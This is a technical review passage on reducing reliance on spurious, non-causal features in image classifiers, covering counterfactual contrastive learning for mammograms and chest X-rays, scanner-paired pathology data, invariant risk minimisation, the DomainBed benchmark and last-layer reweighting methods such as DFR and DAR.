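Roschewitz and colleagues generate a second image of a patient rather than searching the training set for one. Their program calculates how a real mammogram or chest X-ray would have looked on another scanner. Contrastive learning then pulls the representations of the two versions together. The data sets they used record the scanner for each image, so nobody has to infer the non-causal feature from a network's mistakes, but the researchers still had to decide that the scanner is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

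*Counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the first version, used only SimCLR. The 2025 journal version added a second contrastive method and an experiment involving patients' sex.

### Acquisition shift

Acquisition shift is a distribution shift caused by how images are made, for instance with a different device, settings or processing software. It can affect a diagnosis. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a cancer detector had significantly lower sensitivity on mammograms from the Senographe Pristina scanner, possibly because the data contained few of them.

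*Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tested a simple brightness correction, which restricted one scanner's images to the brightness range recommended for display. This improved a breast-density classifier only to a limited extent, partly because X-ray images, unlike CT scans, have no universal brightness standard.

### Making the counterfactual image

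The generator is a structural causal model, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. For a mammogram x from scanner s, the equation is x = f(s, u), where the noise u represents everything else that shaped the image, including the woman's anatomy, her position and any disease.

In a deep structural causal model, a neural network learns f from examples. Roschewitz and colleagues use a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), which has two halves. The encoder summarises the image as a set of numbers z, from coarse to fine detail, and the decoder predicts each pixel from z and the scanner. Let μ(z, s) be that prediction. The program then makes a counterfactual in three steps:

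1. It infers the noise of this particular image. The encoder computes z, and the program records how far each pixel is from its prediction, ε = (x − μ(z, s))/σ, where σ is a fixed scale.
2. It replaces the scanner s with another scanner s′ and leaves z and ε as they were.
3. It runs the decoder again and adds the recorded differences back, which gives μ(z, s′) + σε.

Without the first step, the model would produce some mammogram from scanner s′, but not one of this woman. Because σ is the same for every scanner, it cancels, and the counterfactual is

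$$\tilde{x} = x + \mu(z,s') - \mu(z,s)$$

The program changes the real image only by the difference between the decoder's predictions for the two scanners. If a pixel has the value 0.60 and the decoder predicts 0.55 for the original scanner and 0.70 for the new one, the new value is 0.75. Small details that the decoder can't predict carry over unchanged, which helps preserve signs of disease. But any fine scanner noise that the decoder misses also carries over, and a network could use it to match the two versions of the image.

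### Pairs, and a control without them

For each image, CF-SimCLR picks one of the training scanners at random. It pairs the image with its counterfactual for that scanner, or with the same real image if the scanner is the image's own. It then crops and distorts both versions at random, as in ordinary SimCLR, and treats them as a positive pair. About four in five pairs combine different scanners when there are five scanners, and half do when there are two.

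CF-DINO applies the same idea to DINO-v2, a method without explicit negative pairs. DINO-v2 trains a "student" network to produce the same output as a slowly changing "teacher" network for different crops of one image. DINO-v2 uses two large crops and eight small ones. CF-DINO takes one large crop and four small ones from the real image, and the rest from its counterfactual.

Both methods use many generated images that ordinary contrastive learning does not, so they could do better simply because they have more training data. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained two more networks, SimCLR+ and DINO+, on the same real and generated images but treated each image as a separate example. Any advantage of CF-SimCLR over SimCLR+ must come from the pairing. Few of the studies of generated images include this control.

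Unpaired counterfactuals may even strengthen the scanner feature. In SimCLR+, both views in a positive pair come from the same scanner, so recognising the scanner helps the network distinguish the pair from images taken on other scanners. In the main mammography collection, 90% of the images come from one scanner, so for these images only about 10% of the negatives come from a different scanner. When counterfactuals are added so that five scanners are equally represented, this rises to about 80%.

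### The data sets and the range of labels

| Data set | Training images | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED, five scanners | 223,086 | Mammograms for the generator, pretraining and testing |
| EMBED, Senographe Essential | 10,927 | Mammograms from a held-out scanner |
| VinDr-Mammo | 11,191 | Mammograms from Vietnam, two scanners |
| PadChest | 64,989 | Chest X-rays for the generator, pretraining and testing, two scanners |
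| CheXpert | 13,811 | External chest X-rays |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 8,633 | External chest X-rays |

The chest task is to detect pneumonia. The mammography task is to sort breast density into four classes, which matters for estimating a woman's risk of cancer. For density, the researchers calculate an AUC for each class against the other three and average the four.

The researchers pretrained on all the images without using their labels. They then trained classifiers on the representations with varying numbers of labels, from 3,249 to 64,989 on PadChest and from about 2,200 to 223,000 on EMBED, both by linear probing and by finetuning the whole network.

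For each external data set, they trained the classifier on labelled images from that set before testing it there. This measures how useful the representation is for a hospital with some labels of its own, but not how a finished classifier would perform at a hospital without any.

### Gains with few labels

The table shows how much counterfactual pairs raised the AUC of a linear probe compared with ordinary SimCLR or DINO-v2. One point is 0.01 AUC, and a dash means the paper's text gives no number.

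| Test images | Labels | CF-SimCLR | CF-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED, Clearview CSm | about 2,230 | 3 | 2.8 |
| EMBED, Senograph 2000D | about 2,230 | – | 4 |
| EMBED, Lorad Selenia | about 2,230 | 0.7 | 1 to 1.5 |
| EMBED, Senographe Pristina | about 2,230 | 1.3 | 1 |
| VinDr | 560 to 1,121 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 6 (PlanMed Nuance scanner) |
| PadChest, Imaging scanner | 3,249 | 2.5 | – |
| PadChest, Phillips scanner | 3,249 | 0.6 | – |
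| RSNA | 863 | – | 2 |
| RSNA | 2,158 | – | 3.5 |

The gains are largest on scanners that are rare in the training data, and they shrink as the number of labels grows. On VinDr's PlanMed Nuance scanner, CF-DINO's lead fell from 6 points with 1,121 labels to 2 with 2,803, and disappeared with the full training set. Roschewitz and colleagues explain that with enough labels, a classifier can learn a separate rule for each scanner, so it matters less whether the representation separates images by scanner. Finetuning also reduces the gains because it changes the representation.

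CheXpert is the exception to the general improvement. CF-SimCLR gained 1 to 2 points there, but a linear probe on CF-DINO did slightly worse than one on DINO-v2 with 25% and with 100% of the labels. The researchers advise caution about CheXpert because its labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by a program that made many errors. Those errors are a reason to give less weight to both the gains and the losses on CheXpert.

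The results are averages over three runs, but the paper doesn't state whether each run repeated the pretraining or retrained only the classifier. The error bars also leave out the uncertainty from small test sets. EMBED has only 101 test images from the Senographe Pristina. If 40 of them were in one density class and the AUC were 0.85, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.04. A gain of 1 point on this scanner is therefore weak evidence, even when the methods are tested on the same images.

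### What the pairing contributes

CF-SimCLR consistently beat SimCLR+ on both mammograms and chest X-rays, most clearly on the rare scanners. SimCLR+ improved on ordinary SimCLR for only some scanners. So for SimCLR, most of the reliable gain comes from pairing the generated images, not just from generating them.

The evidence for DINO-v2 is more mixed. CF-DINO beat DINO+ on EMBED, and by a large margin in linear probes on PadChest and RSNA. But the two performed similarly on VinDr, so the gain of 5 to 6 points over ordinary DINO-v2 there seems to come from the additional images. They also performed similarly on chest X-rays after finetuning.

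To check whether the pairs removed information about the scanner, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the scanner from the mammography representations. Its balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across scanners) was 85% for SimCLR, 87% for SimCLR+ and 68% for CF-SimCLR. The 2-point rise for SimCLR+ is consistent with the argument that unpaired images reward the network for recognising scanners, but is too small to confirm it.

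Guessing among five scanners would give 20% accuracy, so CF-SimCLR's representations still contain much information about the scanner. The 68% may understate how much, because the researchers first compressed each representation to 16 numbers. Pairing made the scanner harder to recognise, but a classifier trained on these representations could still use the remaining scanner information.

### How good the generated images have to be

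A generated image should look as if the target scanner had taken it. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with a scanner classifier trained on real images. The classifier assigned 94% of the generated images to the target scanner for PadChest and 77% for EMBED, where four of the five scanners are rare. When an edit fails to change the scanner's appearance, the pair is much like an ordinary SimCLR pair. Some pairs also keep the original scanner, so only about 62% of the EMBED pairs (0.8 × 0.77) and 47% of the PadChest pairs (0.5 × 0.94) look as if they come from two different scanners.

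The researchers also compared three mammography generators. The weakest, trained for a single pass through the data, fooled the scanner classifier 49% of the time. The main one fooled it 77% of the time, and a third, given extra training guided by classifiers, did so 96% of the time. Even with the weakest generator, CF-SimCLR matched or beat ordinary SimCLR. The best generator raised results on the Senographe Pristina by 0.5 to 4 points over the main one but hardly changed those on the Clearview CSm. The researchers conclude that a success rate above 80% is satisfactory. Their clearest evidence that better generators help comes from the Pristina, which had 101 test images.

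A generated image can fool a scanner classifier even if the rest of the image has changed, so the researchers used two further measures. "Composition" measures whether an image stays the same when the program sets the scanner to the one that originally took it. Even a poor generator passes this test, because the two predictions in the formula above cancel and leave the original image. "Reversibility" measures whether changing the scanner and then changing it back restores the image. All three generators also did well on this test.

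### When scanners see different patients

The causal model for the mammograms contains only the scanner and the image. Roschewitz and colleagues left out disease labels because contrastive pretraining is supposed to work without labels, and they expect the noise to capture all other variation. This works only if the scanner is unrelated to the kinds of patients it examines, or if z captures the differences between those patients.

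Suppose two identical scanners serve different clinics. Dense breasts have an average brightness of 0.8 and other breasts 0.4. At clinic A, 70% of the women have dense breasts, and at clinic B, 30% do. If z contains no information about density, the decoder's best prediction is the average for each scanner:

$$\mu(A) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$$

$$\mu(B) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

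Changing the scanner from A to B would then darken every image by 0.16, or 40% of the difference between dense and other breasts, even though the scanners are identical. The contrastive loss would pull the two versions together, training the network to ignore density, which it later has to classify. The image would still pass the reversibility test, because changing the scanner back adds the 0.16 again. A good encoder reduces the error by recording density in z, but the paper doesn't report whether a density classifier's prediction stays the same after the change.

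In their survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) call the usual form of this assumption ignorability. It holds if scanner and outcome are independent once the model accounts for the other recorded variables. If the model includes no other variables, the assumption requires scanner and outcome to be independent without any adjustment.

Tests of a newer chest X-ray generator give some idea of how much such edits can unintentionally change. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared their generator, RadCF, with an HVAE and two others. They changed the camera view and used classifiers to check whether the patient's other attributes stayed the same. The patient's sex stayed the same in 73.4% of the HVAE's images and 94.8% of RadCF's, but the presence or absence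 of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) stayed the same in only 70.6% and 72.6%, respectively.

Some, but not all, of these failures are classifier errors. When RadCF changed the patient's age instead, the effusion classifier found the original status in 82.7% of the images, so changing the view seems to cause additional failures. A change of view alters the image more than most changes of scanner do, and the HVAE in this comparison is not the one used for CF-SimCLR. Still, the results show that a generator can change the disease along with the intended factor. Xing and colleagues say that nearly all image generators of this type assume there are no unrecorded common causes, which is probably false for real data and can't be tested directly from it.

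The scanner label can also be too coarse. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025) found five processing setups on seven Fujifilm systems in the United Kingdom, with large differences in contrast. It also shows that images from one system changed within five months after someone altered the settings. A generator given only the scanner's name may treat such differences as part of the patient's noise and keep them in both images of a pair.

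### Changing sex or disease instead of the scanner

The same procedure can change any recorded factor. Ordinary SimCLR detected pneumonia less well in women, so Roschewitz and colleagues generated chest X-rays that show how a patient might have looked as the other sex. With these pairs, the AUC for women rose by 2 points on PadChest with 3,249 labels and by 5 points on CheXpert with 1,381 labels. The gap between men and women narrowed on all three chest data sets, but on RSNA this was partly because results for men became slightly worse.

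The generated images passed as the other sex only 77% of the time. The experiment also treats sex as irrelevant to how pneumonia appears on an X-ray. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that forcing a network to ignore differences between groups can remove some that matter for diagnosis.

In *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026) worked on outlining the lungs in X-rays. An effusion can make part of a lung opaque, so that a network leaves it out. Effusion is therefore a non-causal feature for this task, although it would be causal if the label were "effusion". The researchers generated versions of each X-ray simulating a different scanner, a different effusion status, or both, and used pixels at the same position as positive pairs.

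They then trained and tested each network on 70 X-rays outlined by hand. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. It was 87.1 without pretraining, 90.9 with SimCLR and 92.3 with an existing pixel-level contrastive method. The two label-free methods with counterfactuals scored 92.8 and 92.3. The gain from the counterfactuals is therefore at most half a point, while scores varied by more than 2 points between the five test folds. The study has no equivalent of SimCLR+, so this gain could also come from the additional images.

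Xing and colleagues used counterfactuals to test and retrain an effusion classifier. As the link between camera view and effusion in the training set grew stronger, the share of predictions that changed when the generator changed the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would not have clearly revealed the problem. Under the strongest link, adding counterfactuals to the training set reduced the share of changed predictions from 59.3% to 11.5%. Because the researchers used the same kind of generated image for training and testing, the low rate does not prove that the classifier would also ignore a real change of view.

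### Real pairs from rescanned tissue

Pathologists can scan the same glass slide on a second machine, so they don't need a generator to see how the tissue looks on another scanner. This is a real intervention on the scanner, since the tissue stays the same. It is harder with X-rays, where a second image means more radiation and the patient may have moved.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices. Their loss, ScanGen, uses the distance d between representations, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

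$$L = (1-\alpha)\,d(m_1,m_2)^2+\alpha\max\big(0,\;r-d(m_1,n_1)\big)^2$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are scans of one specimen on two scanners, and n₁ is a scan of another specimen on the first scanner. The loss pulls m₁ and m₂ together and pushes m₁ and n₁ apart until their distance reaches r. As in Correct-N-Contrast, the positive pair differs in the non-causal feature, here the scanner, while the negative pair shares it.

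The researchers used this loss to train on 54 specimens with five large pretrained networks, then tested on 224 other specimens by predicting a mutation in the EGFR gene. Disagreement between scanners fell by 8% to 69% across the five networks, and the AUC rose by 1.1 to 3.4 points. With 224 specimens, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the evidence that predictions improved is weaker than the evidence that agreement between scanners did.

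The measure of disagreement is also flawed because it divides the standard deviation of a specimen's scores by the absolute value of their mean. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.5, while scores of 1.1 and 1.3 give 0.08, although both pairs differ by 0.2. A network could therefore improve on this measure just by moving its scores away from zero.

The choice of scanners matters too. Agreement improved with more scanners in the training pairs, up to about five. Two similar Leica scanner models appeared most often in the worst combinations. Generated pairs probably also depend on the choice of scanners, since a generator can only imitate scanners in its training data.

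Real pairs also help researchers measure how much the scanner affects a network's representations. *SCORPION* (2025) compared image patches from the same tissue on several scanners. The network's representations of patches from different scanners overlapped substantially when the analysis ignored which patches belonged together, but separated clearly when it measured each patch relative to its copy from a reference scanner.

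Recent results from pathology suggest that removing scanner information need not also remove information about disease. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten networks to be less sensitive to scanner and staining. On average, an index of how far tissue type outweighs medical centre in the representations rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Average performance also improved for nine of the ten networks in predicting gene activity, and for all ten on a set of 63 slide-level tasks. The researchers, who work for the company Waiv, have not published the training recipe, so other groups can't tell whether paired scans produced these gains.

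## Whether causally motivated training beats well-tuned ordinary training

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers who tested their own method and also chose the settings for the ordinary training they compared it with. Those settings can greatly affect the results, as Sagawa and colleagues showed for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Comparisons that tune every method with equal effort are therefore more reliable. Such comparisons have included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs neither edited pictures nor labels for the non-causal feature.

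### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that the training pictures come from several environments, such as different countries or cameras. Researchers usually shuffle such pictures together, which throws away the information about which correlations vary. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow does not. IRM therefore looks for a representation Φ for which one final classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

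$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w, \text{ for every } e$$

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e. Each condition is a training problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version in practice. It fixes the classifier at multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2_{w=1} \Big]$$

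The penalty measures how fast the loss in an environment would change if all the network's outputs there were scaled up or down slightly. If the penalty is zero in every environment, none of them would benefit from a slightly different scaling.

The main experiment uses coloured handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is 5 or higher, but the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a perfect rule based on shape gets 75% right. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matches the label for 80% of the pictures in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but for only 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour gets 85% right across the two training environments and 10% in the test.

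The penalty is larger for the colour rule than for the shape rule. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.85 to the class that the colour indicates. Its output (the logit) is then log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 in size. The slope in each environment is this output times the difference between 0.85 and the true share, which is 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, and the squares add up to 0.015. If the network instead gives 0.75 to the class that the shape indicates, this matches the true share in both environments, so the penalty is zero. But its classification loss over the two environments is higher, at 1.12 against 0.85 for colour. The shape rule therefore has the lower total only if λ is larger than about 20. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a λ of about 91,257, which came from a random search over 50 combinations of settings.

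With ordinary training, the network got 87.4% right in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The first figure is higher than the 85% that any general rule could reach, so the network had also memorised some pictures. With IRM, it got 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey digits, which can't use colour, got 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy without anyone specifying that colour was irrelevant. However, each training picture had to be marked with its environment, and the link between colour and class had to differ between the two training environments.

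### When the training environments are too few

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation for d others changes between environments. If the picture is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses the changing features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it.

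An example with two background features shows why. Suppose that pictures of cows average 2 on "grass" and 1 on "cloud" in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. The averages for camels are the negatives of these, and both features vary randomly by the same amount. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. IRM therefore does not penalize using the sum. Adding a third country, where both features average 1 for cows, would reveal that this relation is not stable either, because the sum there averages only 2. Real photographs have many more background features than most collections have environments.

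If the picture depends on the features in a more complicated way, extra environments may not help much. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features for pictures similar to those in training, and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor for all others. Its IRM penalty is very small because so few training pictures fall outside the familiar regions. With 100 changing features and one choice of region size, the share of pictures outside is at most e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. In a sufficiently different test environment where the correlations reverse, this predictor gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several later variants of IRM.

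The practical version has a further weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each coloured digit to two inputs, the class its shape indicates and the class its colour indicates, each coded as +1 or −1. In one example, shape indicates the wrong class 10% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

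A predictor that outputs 0.956 times the shape value when shape and colour agree, and 0.294 times the shape value when they disagree, clearly uses colour. With squared error, however, its penalty is zero in both environments (apart from rounding), because scaling its outputs would not reduce the error in either. Its errors of 0.30 and 0.33 are lower than the 0.36 for shape alone, so the practical version scores it better than shape alone however large λ is. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time, the error rises to 0.76. In this example the sign of the output still follows the shape, so the yes-or-no decisions stay the same and only the confidence is wrong.

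### DomainBed

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested IRM and seven other methods in the same way as ordinary training. Both had also worked on IRM, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. Their test program, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. The datasets include coloured digits, rotated digits, photographs alongside drawings and cartoons of the same objects, and wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at different locations. DomainBed trains on all but one environment, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every environment.

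Each method got 20 random combinations of settings for each test environment. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three rules for choosing one network from the 20:

- Highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments.
- Highest accuracy when each training environment in turn is left out of training and used for validation.
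- Highest accuracy on pictures from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, because a user would not have such pictures. They included it to see what the methods could achieve with ideal selection.

The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures used to choose the network | All seven: ordinary | All seven: IRM | All seven: best method | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM |
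|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Left-out training environment | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Ordinary training came third, fourth and sixth of the nine methods under the three rules, but no method beat it by a full point. CORAL did best under the first rule and MMD under the other two. Both make the network's features have similar distributions in all environments. IRM's average under the first rule is low mainly because of DomainNet, a large collection where it scored 35.7% against 41.2% for ordinary training. On the wildlife pictures, where each camera has its own background, IRM was 0.7 points ahead of ordinary training under the first rule and about 2 points behind under the other two.

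Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four collections where the researchers compared the two. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger random alterations of the training pictures, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They add that other methods might improve in the same way, so the comparison doesn't refute the earlier work. But it does show that some published gains were smaller than the gains a better network would have achieved without a new method.

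### Choosing the network can undo the training

On the coloured digits, IRM leads by 11.7 points when the researchers choose the network using pictures from the test environment, but has no lead when they use pictures from the training environments. The lead disappears because colour is useful in the training environments, where a network that has learned colour classifies about 85% of held-out pictures correctly and one that has learned shape at most 75%. Even if one of IRM's 20 attempts produced the ideal network, researchers choosing by accuracy on training-environment pictures would pick a failed attempt instead.

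The 52% for ordinary training is an average over three very different tests. When the reversed environment is the test set, the network learns colour and gets about 10% right. When it is one of the training environments, it cancels most of the link between colour and label, so the network learns shape and gets up to 75%. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53. The figures in the table are therefore not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% in the original experiment, which tested only on the reversed environment.

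Leaving out a training environment doesn't solve the problem, because there are only two. Each network then trains on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Similarly, if 95% of the validation pictures show a bird in its usual habitat, a network that uses only habitat scores higher than one that recognises 90% of birds by their anatomy. Only someone with habitat labels could see that the habitat network gets every exception wrong, so Correct-N-Contrast needs these labels for its validation pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

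Class labels alone can sometimes help in choosing a model. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets of pictures, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class was surprisingly effective, even without labels for the non-causal feature. This probably works best when the neglected group makes up much of a class that the model does badly on. It would not help in the bird example, because a rule based on habitat gets 95% accuracy in both classes.

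The study also found that existing methods improve the worst group only for some kinds of shift. To separate the kinds, it splits the probability of a label y into three factors, where c stands for the causal features and a for the other attributes of the picture:

$$P(y|x)=\frac{P(c|y)}{P(c)}\cdot\frac{P(a|y,c)}{P(a|c)}\cdot P(y)$$

In Waterbirds, for example, 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds, 26% have a water background, and 95% of waterbirds are on water. If the bird is so well hidden that c gives no information about the species, the first factor is 1. The second is 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7, and the third is 0.23. Their product is 0.85, so water alone makes the label "waterbird" 85% likely.

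Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of shift:

- A spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test, as in this example.
- Attribute imbalance, in which some attributes are rare in training.
- Class imbalance, in which some labels are rare in training.
- Attribute generalisation, in which the test contains attributes that never occur in training.

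They also warn against judging methods by worst-group accuracy alone, because they found that it conflicts with other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Calling more skin lesions malignant, for instance, can raise worst-group accuracy but also causes more false alarms.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Defenders of causal methods can reply that most of DomainBed does not test the problem those methods address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in six of its seven collections, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. For example, a dog is labelled a dog in both cartoons and photographs. Only the coloured digits contain the kind of shift that IRM was built for, and IRM has a clear advantage there if the right network is chosen.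 Yang and colleagues classify only 4 of their 12 data sets as containing a spurious correlation, so an average over all 12 would also be a poor measure of methods that target such correlations.

Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated the DomainBed result. In the dialogue that ends their paper, two students note that people usually label a picture by looking at it. If the labellers agree and follow the same rules everywhere, the relation between picture and label is stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. The students expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, for example when the picture is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy. Ordinary training can still fail when the relation is stable, because a network trained on too few pictures of cows on beaches may not recognise one, even though every labeller would.

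*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses three versions of a coloured-digit dataset that differ in why colour and label are correlated. In the first, colour depends on the label. In the second, colour depends on whether the researchers flipped the label, so colour and label share a cause. In the third, the researchers select pictures so that colour and label go together, but the probability of the label given the whole picture is the same in every environment. With enough data, ordinary training can therefore approach the right predictor in the third version, but in the first two even a perfect estimate from the training environments is wrong for the test data.

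Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether these are the right data sets. They say that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few cartoons, and they suggest hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

The reply is fair, but it justifies the training method only for people who can also choose the right network. On the coloured digits, choosing it required labelled pictures from the test environment. People who have such pictures can also train on them, so they need to know whether IRM beats a simple method that uses the same pictures in training.

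### Refitting the last layer

One simple way is to keep an ordinarily trained network and refit only its last layer on a small balanced set, in which each background occurs equally often with each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced this method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which is a baseline in several of the tables above.

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Suppose one number responds to the bird and another to water. Ordinary training gives both a large weight because both predict the label. In the balanced set, water is as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, so weighting it no longer reduces the loss, and refitting the layer moves its weight towards zero. DFR works only if ordinary training has taught the network to recognise the bird. Its frequent success is evidence that this often happens, and that much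 of the problem is in the last layer's weights.

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) investigated what limits the method. They used pictures with two halves, one showing an object that determines the label and the other a handwritten digit that correlates with the label in training. They replaced each half in turn with one from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. If replacing the object changes the output by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the object accounts for 75% of the effect. Because the halves are separate, this is close to a clean intervention.

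In an ordinarily trained network, the object accounted for 69.9% of the effect on average. Refitting the last layer raised this to 81.6%, while a network trained without any link between digit and label reached 95.6%. So the refitted network still used the digit much more than necessary.

Chew and Wang blame average pooling. Many networks compute each feature's value at every position in the picture, then average those values just before the last layer. Suppose a feature has the value 6 at the one position showing the bird and 2 at each of three positions showing water. The last layer receives only the average, 3, and half of that comes from the water.

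The last layer can sometimes undo such a mixture. If one feature contains bird plus water and another contains bird plus three times water, three times the first minus the second leaves only bird. But the subtraction amplifies noise, and it fails when all the features mix bird and water in the same proportion. The 81.6% suggests that the last layer could undo only part of the mixing.

Their own method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the average with a weighted sum. For feature j with the value A at position p,

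$$h_j=\sum_p a_{j,p}\,A_{j,p}$$

Average pooling uses the same weight at every position. DAR adds a small network that calculates the weights for each picture, and trains it together with the last layer on the balanced set. This network can give the bird's position a high weight and the water a low one before pooling combines them. With DAR, the object's share of the effect rose to 95.2%. When the researchers trained the same network to predict the digit instead, the share fell to 6.1%, so the balanced set and its labels determine which feature the network selects.

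The next table gives percentage accuracy on the groups where the usual link between label and non-causal feature does not hold. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training after discarding images until the groups are equal in size.

| Data set | Ordinary | Correct-N-Contrast | Balanced subset | GroupDRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and digit halves | 67.5 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
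| Spawrious | 89.2 | 93.2 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 42.1 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 75.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

Methods that don't need the balanced set got its images as extra training data, so every method had access to the same images. Ordinary training still came last on all six data sets. Refitting the last layer added 10 points on average, and DAR added almost 3 more. Using a few balanced images separately therefore helps much more than mixing them in with the rest of the training data.

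Ordinary training on balanced subsets, shown in its own column, has nothing causal in the loss, yet it beat Correct-N-Contrast on every data set. It used labels for the non-causal feature during training, which Correct-N-Contrast did not have. As with the expert's examples in SpurCon, knowing which feature is non-causal helped more than the choice of loss.

GroupDRO beat DAR on Waterbirds, and balanced subsets did slightly better than DAR on Spawrious, although Chew and Wang write that DAR consistently beats the other methods. DAR leads GroupDRO by only 0.1 points on the object and digit halves. DAR beat DFR every time, and its advantage doesn't seem to come just from having more adjustable weights, because also refitting the network's last convolutional layer involves more weights than DAR but helped less.

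The Waterbirds scores are low for every method. DFR got 73.3% in Chew and Wang's experiments but 92.3% worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues. The two measures differ somewhat, but the gap is more likely due to Chew and Wang starting their main experiments from random weights. Refitting can only reweight features the network has already learned, and DAR has the same limit.

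DAR also needs the causal and non-causal features to be in different places. On coloured digits, where every stroke carries both shape and colour, it did about as well as DFR. Outlines drawn by experts also require the features to be in different places.

### Large pretrained models

A large pretrained model might supply the missing information about which features matter. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for it with a thought experiment. Suppose the training set contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. If the task changes from recognising the bird to recognising the background, the pictures and labels stay the same, but the causal and non-causal features swap places. A program therefore needs something besides the labels, such as the word "bird",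 to tell which task it has.

Liu and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find the parts of each picture that correspond to "bird", and then train a classifier to rely on those parts. They acknowledge that CLIP may have learned misleading correlations too, so they prompt it only with "bird" and not with "waterbird" or "landbird". Because "bird" applies equally to every picture, CLIP's output can't pass on a link between one kind of bird and its background.

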